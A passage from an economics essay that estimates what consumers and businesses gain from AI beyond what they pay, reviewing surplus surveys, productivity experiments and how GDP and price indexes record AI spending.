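Other choices push the estimate down. The total leaves out everyone aged 65 or over, although the survey included older adults. Respondents may not have thought about AI inside other products, such as the summaries at the top of search results. The researchers also suspect that people would want more than 12 times as much to give up AI for a year as for a month, because a short break is easier to plan around. The Facebook experiments support this only weakly, since people wanted 4.5 times as much to give up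 Facebook for a month as for a week, and a month is about 4.3 weeks.

### Work use and the value of a single model

Almost half of the respondents (48.6%) also use AI for their jobs. Across all respondents, the average estimate of the share of their work that AI supports is about 20%, and the median is 10%. A programmer who refuses $500 to give up AI for a month may be thinking about longer hours or a bad performance review, which would be a real loss to them. But calling the whole $172 billion a household benefit is misleading, and adding it to an estimate of what businesses gain from AI would count some of the same benefit twice.

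Respondents also imagined losing every AI tool at once, and the value of the whole category can't be divided among individual products, as Marshall warned about goods that serve the same purpose. The card data suggest that the products are close substitutes. Egan and colleagues found that people differ a lot in how much they like AI in general but much less in which provider they prefer, and that a second service is worth less to someone who already has one. The survey results are consistent with this, since valuations did not differ clearly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, or between people who used one tool and people who used several.

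The $172 billion therefore doesn't estimate what any one lab's model is worth. It also compares today's tools with no AI, so it doesn't show how much value the latest models added over the previous generation.

### Surplus compared with revenue

In August 2025, Collis and Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that Americans gained $97 billion from generative AI in 2024, while OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned about $7 billion in American revenue from it. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* quotes the passage. The $97 billion is 82.3 million users × $98 per month × 12 months. By these figures, the companies captured about 7% of the gains, and Collis says the other 93% went to consumers.

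The $98 mean is probably too high for 2024. The slides date the survey behind it to the end of that year, but the 2026 paper gives the same mean for July 2025. The paper also mentions a December 2024 survey of 502 people, which found a median valuation of only $0.52. If the paper's dates are right, the $97 billion estimate applies a mid-2025 valuation to 2024's users.

For 2025, the paper compares its estimates with $14.2 billion, which it calls global revenue from AI tools in one place and global consumer revenue in another. The figure comes from a July 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner of worldwide "end-user spending" on generative AI models. It seems too low to cover revenue from all customers, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone took in roughly $16 billion that year, judging by Anthropic's accounts and OpenAI's run-rates. But it is a reasonable upper bound on what American consumers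 spent.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run-rate in September 2026 was $121 billion, two thirds of the July surplus estimate. But most of that revenue comes from businesses and much of it from abroad, while the surplus estimate covers only American users. The ratio is therefore not evidence that the labs suddenly began capturing a large part of the value. A fair comparison needs spending by American consumers only, which no company publishes.

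Two rough calculations set limits on the consumer surplus. The first starts from card payments. Applying the 2.9% paying share found by Egan and colleagues to 206 million adults gives 6 million paying users, nearly all of whom spend $30 a month or less. Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) found that about 3% of the bank's customer households paid for AI. The median payment was $20 a month, and 7% of payers spent more than $100. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports a PNC Bank figure of about 2% of households. Together these suggest that American consumers spend $2–3 billion a year on AI. That may be too low, because a subscription bought through a phone's app store can appear on a card statement as a payment to Apple or Google.

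The second calculation uses the labs' revenue. Consumers accounted for about 60% of OpenAI's revenue and about 20% of Anthropic's at the beginning of 2026, according to estimates cited by Egan and colleagues. Applying those shares to first-quarter revenue gives about $17 billion in annualized consumer revenue. That figure is too high for the United States because it covers consumers worldwide, although it leaves out Google and smaller providers.

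| Surplus estimate | Revenue or spending | Surplus per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $97 billion, 2024 | $7 billion: four companies' US revenue | $14 |
| $116 billion, July 2025 | $14.2 billion: forecast worldwide spending | $8 |
| $183 billion, July 2026 | $121 billion: OpenAI and Anthropic, all customers worldwide | $1.50 |
| $172 billion, March 2026 | $17 billion: OpenAI and Anthropic, consumers worldwide | $10 |
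| $172 billion, March 2026 | $2–3 billion: US consumers' card payments | $60–90 |

The last two rows come closest to comparing surplus and spending on the same basis, and they put the surplus at between 10 and 90 times what American consumers pay. The captured share would then be between about 1% and 9%. A ratio near the top of the range would be very high compared with Uber's $1.57 of surplus per dollar spent, or with video streaming, where the 2019 study found that the median user's surplus was 5 to 10 times the subscription price. It is less surprising for a product that most people use for free, because free users add to the surplus but not to the spending.

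Any weakness in the surplus estimate also affects these ratios. If the surplus were $89 billion, the result with a $200 cap, the ratios would range from about 5 to 45. The ratio falls to about one only with the median-based surplus of $16 billion and the highest estimate of spending, and both of those choices are extreme. Consumers almost certainly gain more from AI than they pay for it, but nobody knows the ratio to within a factor of five.

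Egan and colleagues used the card payment data to estimate demand for each service, and they also concluded that consumers will keep a large share of the surplus unless one lab's models become clearly better than the others. Depending on the provider, 20% to 45% of subscribers are still paying a year later, a lower share than for many other subscriptions. Paying customers seem to find it easy to leave, perhaps because the free versions are good enough.

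### Surplus that may be illusory

Even if people would accept the sums they name, those sums may be a poor measure of how much better off the product makes them.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) ran a randomized experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These people spent more time with family and friends, knew less about the news, held less polarized views and reported being happier. Afterwards they used Facebook less and valued it less than before, so the paper concluded that the standard measure may overstate consumer surplus. If people learn from a month away that they need a product less than they thought, the value they first put on it partly reflected habit.

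No comparable experiment on AI carries the same weight. After a month without chatbots, some people might discover that they write better without help, and others might discover how much time the tools saved. Habit could also inflate valuations. A student who has used AI for every essay may want a lot of money to go without it because they never learned to write one unaided. The surveys measure surplus as the loss from giving up AI now, which can be much larger than the gain from having had it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out digital addiction and the loss or gain of expertise.

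A second problem arises when the value of a product depends on other people using it. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) studied the value that particular social connections create, using real-stakes choice experiments on 19,923 users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X. Such dependence can leave people worse off. Suppose a teenager would want $50 to leave a social network while all her friends stayed, but would pay $20 for everyone, herself included, to leave. The standard method records a surplus of $50, even though she would rather the product didn't exist. Economists call this a product market trap.

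Economists have tested for such a trap among TikTok and Instagram users. They first measured surplus in the standard way, by asking how much users would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked about a large-scale deactivation that would include other people in the user's network. On average, users wanted to be paid to leave by themselves but would have paid to have everyone leave.

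Giving up a chatbot doesn't cut people off from their friends, so the trap should be weaker for most uses. A recipe or an explanation of a tax form is just as useful whether or not the neighbors have one. The trap could still operate where people compete. If every applicant for a job uses AI to polish a cover letter, nobody gains an advantage, yet each would want payment to be the only one without it. The AI surveys asked people only about giving up the tools while others kept them, so they can't separate this competitive value from the rest. A second question about a month in which nobody had access to AI would help show how large it is.

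In the 2019 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded to the general objection that a product may harm its users or other people. They agreed, but added that "the same can be true for any goods purchased in markets". Revenue has the same fault. For example, a lab's revenue includes the full price of a subscription that a job applicant buys only to keep up with other applicants.

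## Value that businesses gain from AI beyond what they pay

Businesses supplied about two thirds of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue in the second quarter of 2026, if each company's mix of business and consumer customers had not changed since the start of the year. A business gains from AI when the costs it saves, or the profit on its extra output, exceed its AI bill. Suppose an insurer pays staff $30 to process a claim, and AI cuts that to $18 while using $2 of tokens. The insurer saves $12 and pays $2, so its surplus is $10 a claim, while the lab records only the $2 as revenue.

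### Who ends up with the gain

The insurer can keep the $10 until its rivals start using AI too. Competition then pushes the price of insurance down towards the lower cost, just as competition between labs that sell similar models pushes the price of those models towards cost.

In the earlier market, customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p. Suppose each unit costs $50 to produce, and AI saves $12 of labor per unit but costs $2 per unit, so the cost of each unit falls to $40. The table compares a market with many competing firms to a market with only one.

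| | Many competing firms | One firm |
|---|---|---|
| Price before and after AI | $50, then $40 | $75, then $70 |
| Units sold before and after | 50, then 60 | 25, then 30 |
| Rise in firms' profit | $0 | $275 |
| Rise in customers' surplus | $550 | $137.50 |
| AI bill | $120 | $60 |

The single firm passes on half of its cost saving, because the lower price brings in enough extra sales to raise its profit. The competing firms pass on all of theirs and make no more profit than before, although AI has created $550 of value for $120 of spending. That value goes to their customers, many of whom may never have used a chatbot. The surveys of AI users in the last section leave this gain out.

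More than 80% of firms that use generative AI report no tangible effect on company-wide earnings, according to a McKinsey survey cited in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025). Both useless AI and useful AI in a competitive industry would produce this result, so profits alone can't show whether the technology works, though people often take the figure as a sign that it doesn't. The survey also predates the coding agents that drove most of the AI labs' growth in 2026.

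Most evidence on how much of the savings from AI has reached customers is indirect. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) describes a study by Cai and colleagues of business registrations, which found that after ChatGPT's release more first-time founders started companies and new firms had smaller founding teams. If AI makes it cheaper to enter an industry, established firms will find it harder to keep their savings instead of passing them on to customers.

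### Pricing saved hours at the hourly wage

Because profits are a poor guide, most estimates start from workers' time:

gain = hours saved × hourly pay × number of workers

Suppose a firm buys a $30 monthly subscription for each of its 100 employees, who cost it $40 an hour. If each saves 2.2 hours a week, roughly what American users report, the firm gains time worth about $38,000 a month and pays $3,000. If only 39 of the 100 use the tool in a typical week, which is the national rate, the gain is about $15,000. A subscription pays for itself if it saves 45 minutes a month, so even pessimistic assumptions tend to give a large surplus.

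Unlike profits, the formula includes gains that the firm passes on to its customers. But it assumes that workers know how much time they saved, that an hour saved produces an hour's worth of something else, and that the work was worth doing.

### What workers report

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask a nationally representative sample of American workers each quarter whether they used generative AI for their job in the previous week. Users estimate how many more hours the same work would have taken without it, and non-users count as saving nothing. By this measure, AI saved 1.4% of all work hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Managers saved more, 3.5% in early 2026, according to FRED's series of the same name for management jobs.

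The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of employed adults had used AI for work in the previous week. Dividing the total saving of 2.2% by that share gives a saving of about 5.5% of users' hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. An early result from the same survey, published in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), was 5.4%. The saving per user has therefore hardly changed even though the models have improved greatly, and nearly all the growth in the total came from new users.

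The survey result may understate how much the heaviest users have gained from better models. The top answer in the survey is "more than 4" hours, so a programmer who saved 20 hours gives the same answer as one who saved five. New users may also use AI less than early adopters do, which would hide a rise in time saved among people who have used it all along.

In another survey, *The Work AI Index 2026*, Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) report savings of 11 hours a week, five times the figure from Bick and colleagues. The report comes from the research institute of Glean, a company that sells AI to workplaces, and it also describes unrecorded time that staff spend supervising the tools. The size of the gap suggests that estimates depend heavily on who is surveyed and what they are asked.

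### What happens to the saved time

An employee who finishes a report an hour early can start another one, check the first more carefully, or go home. Bick and colleagues' question does not distinguish between these, although only the employee gains from going home early.

Payroll records offer a partial check on how much businesses gain from AI. Humlum and Vestergaard linked Danish workers' answers about ChatGPT to official pay and hours records in 11 occupations where the tool should be useful. Fruits and Stout report that the study found essentially no effect on pay or hours through 2024. Employers may still have received more output from the same hours, or the time savings may have been small. The data also end before agents became common, so they provide little evidence about the tools businesses now spend most on.

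A survey by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, likewise found that 83% of small and medium-sized firms using generative AI had not changed their staffing. Unless those firms are producing more or better work, their savings are only theoretical.

Extra output from one stage of work can also build up before the next. A laboratory that thinks of ideas twice as fast but runs experiments at the old speed gets few extra results. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, applies a standard economic formula to a researcher who produces eight times as much code: value = code^a × other work^(1 − a), where a is the importance of code. If a were one third and other work stayed the same, eight times the code would double the value of the research.

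### Anthropic's estimates from conversations

To avoid relying on workers' memories, Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 anonymized conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional with and without AI (*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, 2025). Claude estimated that the average task would have taken 1.4 hours and cost $55 in labor without AI, and that its help cut the time by about 80%, to roughly 17 minutes. At those rates, one conversation saves about $44 in labor, enough to pay for two months of a $20 subscription.

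To test the method, Anthropic gave Claude the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks with known completion times. The rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for developers who knew the projects. Claude is therefore nearly as good as developers at telling long tasks from short ones, but the test covered only software tasks and only how long they take without AI.

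An 80% saving means that an hour of work with AI replaces five hours without it. In the American survey, workers used AI during 6.3% of their hours and saved 2.2%, so an hour of work with AI replaced only about an hour and 20 minutes. Much of the difference probably arises because Anthropic did not count the time people spend checking Claude's answers, correcting them and fitting them into a finished product.

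In its January 2026 report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) lowered its productivity estimate to account for tasks Claude fails. It judged that Claude succeeded at 67% of tasks in its chat app and 49% of those sent through the API. Its original estimates of time saved implied that universal adoption would add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade. Scaling each saving by the task's success rate reduced this to 1.2 points for the chat app and 1.0 for the API. If the tasks in a job are also hard to substitute for one another, so that the parts AI can't speed up hold back the rest, the figures drop to 0.8 and 0.6. If workers can easily shift towards the tasks AI does well, the estimate before allowing for failures rises above two points.

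Another weakness of the $55 figure is that it counts what a professional's time would cost, whether or not anyone would have paid for it. A person who asks Claude for a legal memo out of curiosity, for example, hasn't saved a lawyer's fee. Only 46% of the chat conversations in the January report were for work.

### Time saved on tasks that weren't worth doing

When a task takes less time, people do more of it, including versions they would not have bothered with before. In an example from METR (2026), a note on measuring productivity, an engineer spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

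With AI, the original work would take six hours instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33%. The new, larger amount of work takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, a gain of 50%. The increase in value is between these two figures. It is 41% if value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests.

The gap widens as AI gets better. If a pull request that used to take five hours now takes one, the three measures become 67%, 200% and 124%. Estimates based on what people do with AI today, such as Anthropic's, are closest to the 200% figure. METR calls tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick "Cadillac tasks". An example is building an elaborate dashboard for data that a simple chart would have covered.

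METR also argues that this problem affects Anthropic's economy-wide figures. Anthropic matched each conversation to a category in a government list of job tasks, then applied the time saving to all work in that category. People bring Claude the memos it can write quickly and write the difficult ones themselves, so the saving on an average memo could be much smaller.

Workers seem to distinguish between working faster and producing more value when asked about each separately. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast, but the median answers about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Seven people reported at least a tenfold rise in value on more than one question. METR could inspect public work from two of them and judged that both had exaggerated.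 It recruited respondents partly through its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

The same respondents said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the value of an employee's work. Employees also value AI for the tedium it removes, which an employer's valuation would not include.

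### Experiments with developers and other workers

Randomized experiments don't rely on people's guesses about how much time AI saves them. In METR's first such experiment, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had sped them up, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points. If other workers overestimate by a similar amount, the survey figures could be several times too high.

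METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new ones 4% faster, but both confidence intervals include no effect (METR, 2026). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten most.

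METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because some developers refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one said giving up AI was "like trying to get across the city walking". Developers who turned down $50 an hour to avoid doing half their work without AI in effect put a dollar value on using it, much like the Facebook users who refused payment to log off. Their refusals are good evidence that they like working with AI, but weaker evidence that it makes them more productive, because the first group had badly misjudged AI's effect on their productivity.

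Experiments in other jobs have mostly found clear gains. In a study summarized by Fruits and Stout, customer-support agents at a large company resolved 15% more issues per hour with an AI assistant, and the least skilled fifth resolved 36% more. This is stronger evidence for employers than time saved on a test exercise, because the company counted finished work and customers stayed as satisfied as before. Three field experiments with nearly 5,000 developers found a 26% rise in completed tasks. But consultants who used GPT-4 on a task slightly beyond its abilities did worse than those without it, because they trusted plausible wrong answers.

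Better models seem to save more time. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tested consulting, data-analysis and management tasks and found that each year of progress in the leading models reduced completion time by 8%. A task that takes an hour with one year's model would take about 55 minutes with the next year's. That is a small gain compared with how much benchmark scores can change in a year. However, the experiment measured people working alongside a model, and an agent that does the whole task could save far more time.

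### Gains that come out of a rival's pocket

A firm's gain from AI can be much larger or smaller than society's. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode quoted earlier, Dylan Patel says that the trading firm Jane Street, which sponsors the podcast, makes far more from Anthropic's models than Anthropic makes in profit from selling them. He says Meta gains in the same way by using AI to improve its advertising and keep people on its apps longer. Patel gives no figures for either company's gain, but the claim is plausible because a firm that handles billions of dollars can profit from a very small improvement.

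Suppose two trading firms compete for $100 million a year of profit from spotting mispriced shares, and whichever has the faster model gets nearly all of it. Each would pay up to $50 million a year for the model, because a firm without it would lose its half to the other. If the lab charges each firm $20 million, both pay, and they split the $100 million as they did before. The lab earns $40 million, and the only benefit to anyone else is that share prices become accurate slightly sooner.

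Economists use the term "business stealing" for profit that a firm takes from its competitors. Most real cases combine business stealing with some gain to society. Better advertising, for example, may help people find a product they prefer, but it may also move them between two products they like equally. When AI helps a firm cut its costs, society usually gains more than the firm does, because customers get part of the saving and rivals can copy the method. A firm's willingness to pay for AI can therefore be higher or lower than society's gain from it.

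### Business surplus compared with spending

Americans earn roughly $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so saving 2.2% of work hours would be worth about $280 billion a year at average pay. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue from businesses ran at about $48 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, again using the early-2026 shares. The next table subtracts that spending from the gain under different assumptions about how much of the reported saving is real and becomes useful output.

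| Share of reported saving that becomes output | Gain per year | Surplus after AI spending | Surplus per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $280 billion | $232 billion | $4.80 |
| Half | $140 billion | $92 billion | $1.90 |
| A quarter | $70 billion | $22 billion | $0.50 |
| About a sixth | $48 billion | $0 | $0 |

The $48 billion overstates spending by including customers outside America and understates it by leaving out Google, Microsoft and the software companies that resell the labs' models. Spending cannot exceed the industry's worldwide revenue, which Exponential View put at about $175 billion a year in June. Even if spending were that high, the full $280 billion would leave a surplus, but half of it would not.

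The estimated gain could also be too low or too high. It may be too low because it leaves out improvements in the quality of work and values every saved hour at average pay, although people who use AI at work tend to earn more. It also misses work that software sends straight to a model, since there is no employee to survey. It may be too high because workers can misjudge how much time they save, like the developers who thought they were faster when they were slower. A surplus of zero to five dollars for each dollar of spending is a fair summary of the survey evidence, but the figure could be higher if automated work is worth a great deal.

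Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the two labs' business revenue roughly doubled, while the reported share of hours saved went from 2.16% to 2.17%. Most of the new revenue came from heavy use of agents, particularly by programmers, and the survey detects gains from such use poorly because it caps answers. The extra tokens may also have gone to work of little value.

METR suggests an experiment that could help separate these explanations. Researchers would ask employers, rather than employees, how much they would need to be paid to lose AI for a month, and would actually take the tools away from some of them.

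## What GDP and price statistics record of AI

American GDP statistics have no separate line for AI. A dollar spent on AI can add a dollar, a few cents or nothing to GDP, depending on who spends it and on what. Statisticians use a price index to convert that spending into real output, and AI prices fall much faster than most official indexes do.

### Where AI spending enters GDP

An American household that pays an American lab $20 for a month's subscription adds $20 to US consumer spending and to GDP. A foreign subscriber's $20 is an export and also adds to GDP.

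An American firm's spending on AI tokens usually adds nothing to GDP by itself. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a software company that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and writes a program that it sells for $100. The AI provider adds $25 of value, and the software company adds $75, its $100 in sales minus the $25 bill. GDP rises by $100, as it would have if the company had written the same program by hand. AI raises GDP here only if the company writes more programs, or better ones. Most of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, so even very fast growth in that revenue can have little direct effect on GDP.

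Some business purchases count in full. In another of their examples, a telecommunications company pays $100 for a customer-service application with AI built in. The application will last for years, so it counts as investment and adds $100 to GDP. If the company builds the application itself, statisticians still add its estimated value to GDP, $50 for the research and $50 for the software, although there was no sale.

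Free chatbots, which most users rely on, barely appear in GDP and price statistics. If a lab buys $5 of computing from a cloud company to serve a free user, the cloud company adds $5 to GDP and the lab, which sells that user nothing, subtracts $5. Advertising doesn't change this, because an advertiser's payment to the lab counts as an input to whatever the advertiser sells. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Impact of Free Goods on Real Household Consumption*, argue that advertising spending is a poor measure of what households gain.

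Data centers are much easier to find in the accounts because they count as investment, but imports offset much of their effect on GDP. Suppose a cloud company spends $100 million on a data center, including $60 million for imported chips. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $60 million, and GDP rises by $40 million. Statisticians subtract the imports because the investment figure includes foreign production, not because imports harm the economy.

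*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, estimates the buildout's effect on growth by adding up investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then adjusting for trade in computer equipment. Axios (2026) reports the results for two quarters, shown here in percentage points of annualized GDP growth.

| Quarter | AI-related investment | Net imports of computer equipment | Total effect |
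|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | +0.75 | −0.61 | +0.14 |
| First quarter of 2026 | +1.18 | −0.45 | +0.73 |

The total for early 2026 was about a third of that quarter's 2.1% growth and five times the previous quarter's total, although investment's contribution rose by only about half.

GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) reported that the first estimate for that quarter showed investment in computers growing at a 37.4% rate. But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. That comparison leaves out the construction of data centers and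 power stations, most of which is domestic.

These figures are approximate because the categories are broad. Computer investment includes ordinary office machines, and software investment includes programs with no AI in them. Company accounts are similarly broad. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, with much of the rest in warehouses and logistics.

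Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, instead estimated AI computing from data centers' electricity use, chip types and chip rental prices. They put American spending on AI computing at $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. BEA's director, Arora (2026), promised in June that the agency would publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year.

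### Owned computing and rented computing

If an insurer buys a server, it makes an investment. If it rents the same capacity from a cloud company, the cloud company makes the investment and the insurer pays a running cost. National GDP is about the same in both cases, but the figures for each industry differ.

Suppose an insurer's output is worth $100 after it has paid its other suppliers. If it owns its computers, its value added is $100. If it rents them for $20, its value added is $80 and the other $20 is credited to the cloud industry. The insurer's measured output per worker is then 20% lower, even though the same staff do the same work. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, argue that AI bills create this distortion on a large scale, because most firms use models they don't own. Industry statistics then make AI look more concentrated in the technology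 sector than it is.

The 2025 System of National Accounts, the latest version of the international standard for compiling GDP, deals with part of the problem. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) explain in *Making AI Count* that it classifies AI as a distinct type of software and recommends counting data as an asset, valued at the cost of producing it. According to Bontadini and colleagues, it also counts a software license of a year or more as the customer's asset, and a long-term contract for dedicated cloud hardware as the customer's investment if the customer bears the risks of operating the hardware. Neither rule covers a firm that pays for tokens as it uses them, which is how businesses buy most of their AI.

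Some of the tokens that firms buy create lasting assets. If a firm spends $50,000 on tokens to write an internal program that it will use for five years, statisticians should count the program as investment, which would add at least $50,000 to GDP. If the firm reports the tokens as an ordinary running cost, GDP omits that investment. Tokens used to answer customer emails are a running cost, and leaving them out of investment is correct. The bill looks the same for both uses, so statisticians would have to ask firms what they did with the tokens to correct the accounts.

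### Turning spending into real output

To measure how much an industry's output has grown, statisticians divide its sales by a price index, known as a deflator. Suppose customers buy 100 tasks at $1 each. A year later the same task costs 10 cents, and they buy 500. Spending has halved, from $100 to $50, but the 500 tasks would have cost $500 at the first year's price, so real output is five times larger.

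| Fall in price that the index detects | Real output in year one | Real output in year two | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $50 | −50% |
| 50% | $100 | $100 | 0% |
| 90% | $100 | $500 | +400% |

An index that misses the fall in price turns a fivefold expansion into an industry that has shrunk by half.

A price index can easily miss a fall like this. Statisticians usually follow the price of the same product over time, so that they don't confuse a change in price with a change in quality. If a lab launches a new model that does the task for a tenth of the price but doesn't change what it charges for the old one, an index that follows the old model shows no change. When statisticians later replace the old model with the new one in their sample, they may treat the whole price difference as a difference in quality, and the fall never enters the index.

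Tracking the prices of the same models over time would work badly for AI, because labs rarely change the price of a model they already sell. Zhang and colleagues found that on OpenRouter, the average price of the same models rose by 11% a year, while the price of a model with fixed features fell by 71% a year. If spending doubled over a year, real output would have grown by 80% using the first price change and by about 590% using the second.

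The effect on GDP of mismeasuring AI output depends on who buys the AI. If a software company pays $25 for a code generator and statisticians underestimate how much AI service the $25 bought, they underestimate the AI provider's output and the software company's inputs by the same amount, and the two errors cancel in GDP. Measured productivity is too low for the AI provider and too high for its customer. The errors don't cancel when the buyer is a household or a foreigner. American households pay roughly $3 billion a year for AI by card, about 0.01% of GDP, so even a sixteenfold improvement in what that money buys would add less than 0.1 percentage points to a year's growth. Sales abroad are larger, and a wrong deflator for them could matter more.

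Another problem is that statisticians value software that firms write for themselves by what it cost to make. Suppose a bank's new payroll system would have cost $1 million in programmers' time without AI, but costs $400,000 in wages and tokens with it. Recorded investment falls by 60%. If the price index follows programmers' wages and the price of tokens, rather than the price of a finished system, real investment falls by about 60% too, even though the bank has the same system. Coyle and Poquiz raise a similar difficulty with advertisements, films and songs made with AI, which may be worth as much as before but cost almost nothing to produce.

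### How statisticians price software, cloud computing and AI

Statisticians have already dealt with rapid improvement in computers by using hedonic adjustment, which estimates what buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or speed, and then tracks the price of a machine with a fixed set of features. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) notes that the official American consumer price index for computers fell by three quarters between 2005 and 2018, even though few people paid three quarters less for their computers.

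Highfill and colleagues describe how the United States measures software and cloud prices as of January 2025. For packaged software, BEA takes the producer prices that the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects from software publishers, leaving out games, and adjusts them for quality. For cloud computing, it has recently supplemented the producer price indexes with quality-adjusted prices from a private company, 451 Research. AI has no price index of its own, and Highfill and colleagues expect that statisticians would need private data to build one.

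Existing price indexes probably show prices falling too slowly. Coyle (2024) describes engineering-based estimates showing that the cost of computation has fallen substantially faster than any official price index. Korinek and McKelvey write that official statisticians treat price falls of 20–30% a year as outliers, even in fast-moving technology industries. They also cite an older case in which the official telecommunications price index was too high by about 2.3 percentage points a year because statisticians were slow to include mobile phones.

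Hedonic adjustment may not suit AI well. It needs a fixed list of features, and Bontadini and colleagues argue that AI models improve in jumps that don't fit such a list. They divide each new model's price by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. From GPT-4's launch in March 2023 to March 2026, the price per token of leading models fell by an average of 24.5% a year, and the capability-adjusted price fell by 38.5% a year. The trend is based on only 19 model releases, and the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted figure runs from 14% to 56%.

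Dividing by a score wrongly treats the score as a quantity of output. A model that scores 150 is counted as producing 15% more output per token than one that scores 130, but it may do jobs the weaker model can't do at all, or be no better for a customer with simple needs.

Korinek and McKelvey instead measured quality by benchmark performance. They tracked the cheapest model in each performance band on OpenRouter and found that the price per token within a band fell by 97% a year. Answers also became 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer fell more slowly, by about 94% a year, or roughly sixteenfold. Spending on computing grew by 142% in 2025. The next table combines that growth with different price estimates to show how much the real output of AI services depends on the deflator.

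| Annual change in price | Source | Growth in real output in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No adjustment | 2.4-fold |
| −24.5% | Bontadini and colleagues, price per token | 3.2-fold |
| −38.5% | Bontadini and colleagues, adjusted for capability | 3.9-fold |
| −71% | Zhang and colleagues, fixed features | 8-fold |
| −94% | Korinek and McKelvey | 39-fold |

The same spending is consistent with growth of 140% or 3,800%, depending on how it is adjusted for prices. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the whole AI sector grew by less than 3,800% a year, though still by more than 2,000%, because they assume that half of all computing goes into research and training, where they use a deflator that falls by only two thirds a year.

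Their deflator, like Epoch AI's price series, tracks only the cheapest option. Bontadini and colleagues instead follow the leading labs' main models at launch, which is closer to what most businesses spend money on but leaves out the cheap models that have improved fastest. A deflator for official use would need to weight prices by what customers buy.

Even a perfect measure of quality-adjusted output would not measure value. Conversable Economist objects that AI output can grow by 2,000% in a year without its value to users growing by anything like as much, because extra speed and power may be worth less and less. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes gains very little when a recipe's computing cost falls from a tenth of a cent to a hundredth. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute,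 though the paper was written in a separate role.)

A proposed second set of accounts, "AI GDP", would treat the AI sector as a separate economy that trades with the human one. AI companies' sales of model use would count as exports from the AI economy, the electricity they use would count as an import, and training a model would count as investment. These accounts would show the sector's growth even when most of its output goes into other firms' products, though the measured growth would still depend on the choice of deflator.

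### Adding new and free goods through GDP-B

GDP-B extends GDP to count consumers' gains from new and free goods. A new product has no price in the year before it appears, so Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *GDP-B*, use its reservation price for that year, which is the lowest price at which nobody would buy it.

In the earlier market, people buy 100 − p units at a price of p, so the reservation price is 100. Suppose these people spend 400,000 a year in total and the product goes on sale at a price of 10. They buy 90 units for 900 and spend 900 less on other things. Their total spending and the prices of the things they already bought haven't changed, so ordinary statistics show no growth.

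If the reservation price is used as last year's price, the product's price has fallen from 100 to 10. At last year's prices, this year's purchases would have cost 408,100 (399,100 for other things and 9,000 for the new product), 2% more than last year's purchases cost. At this year's prices, both years' purchases cost the same. American GDP averages these two kinds of comparison, which here gives growth of about 1%. That is about 4,000 out of 400,000, close to the consumer surplus of 4,050 at a price of 10.

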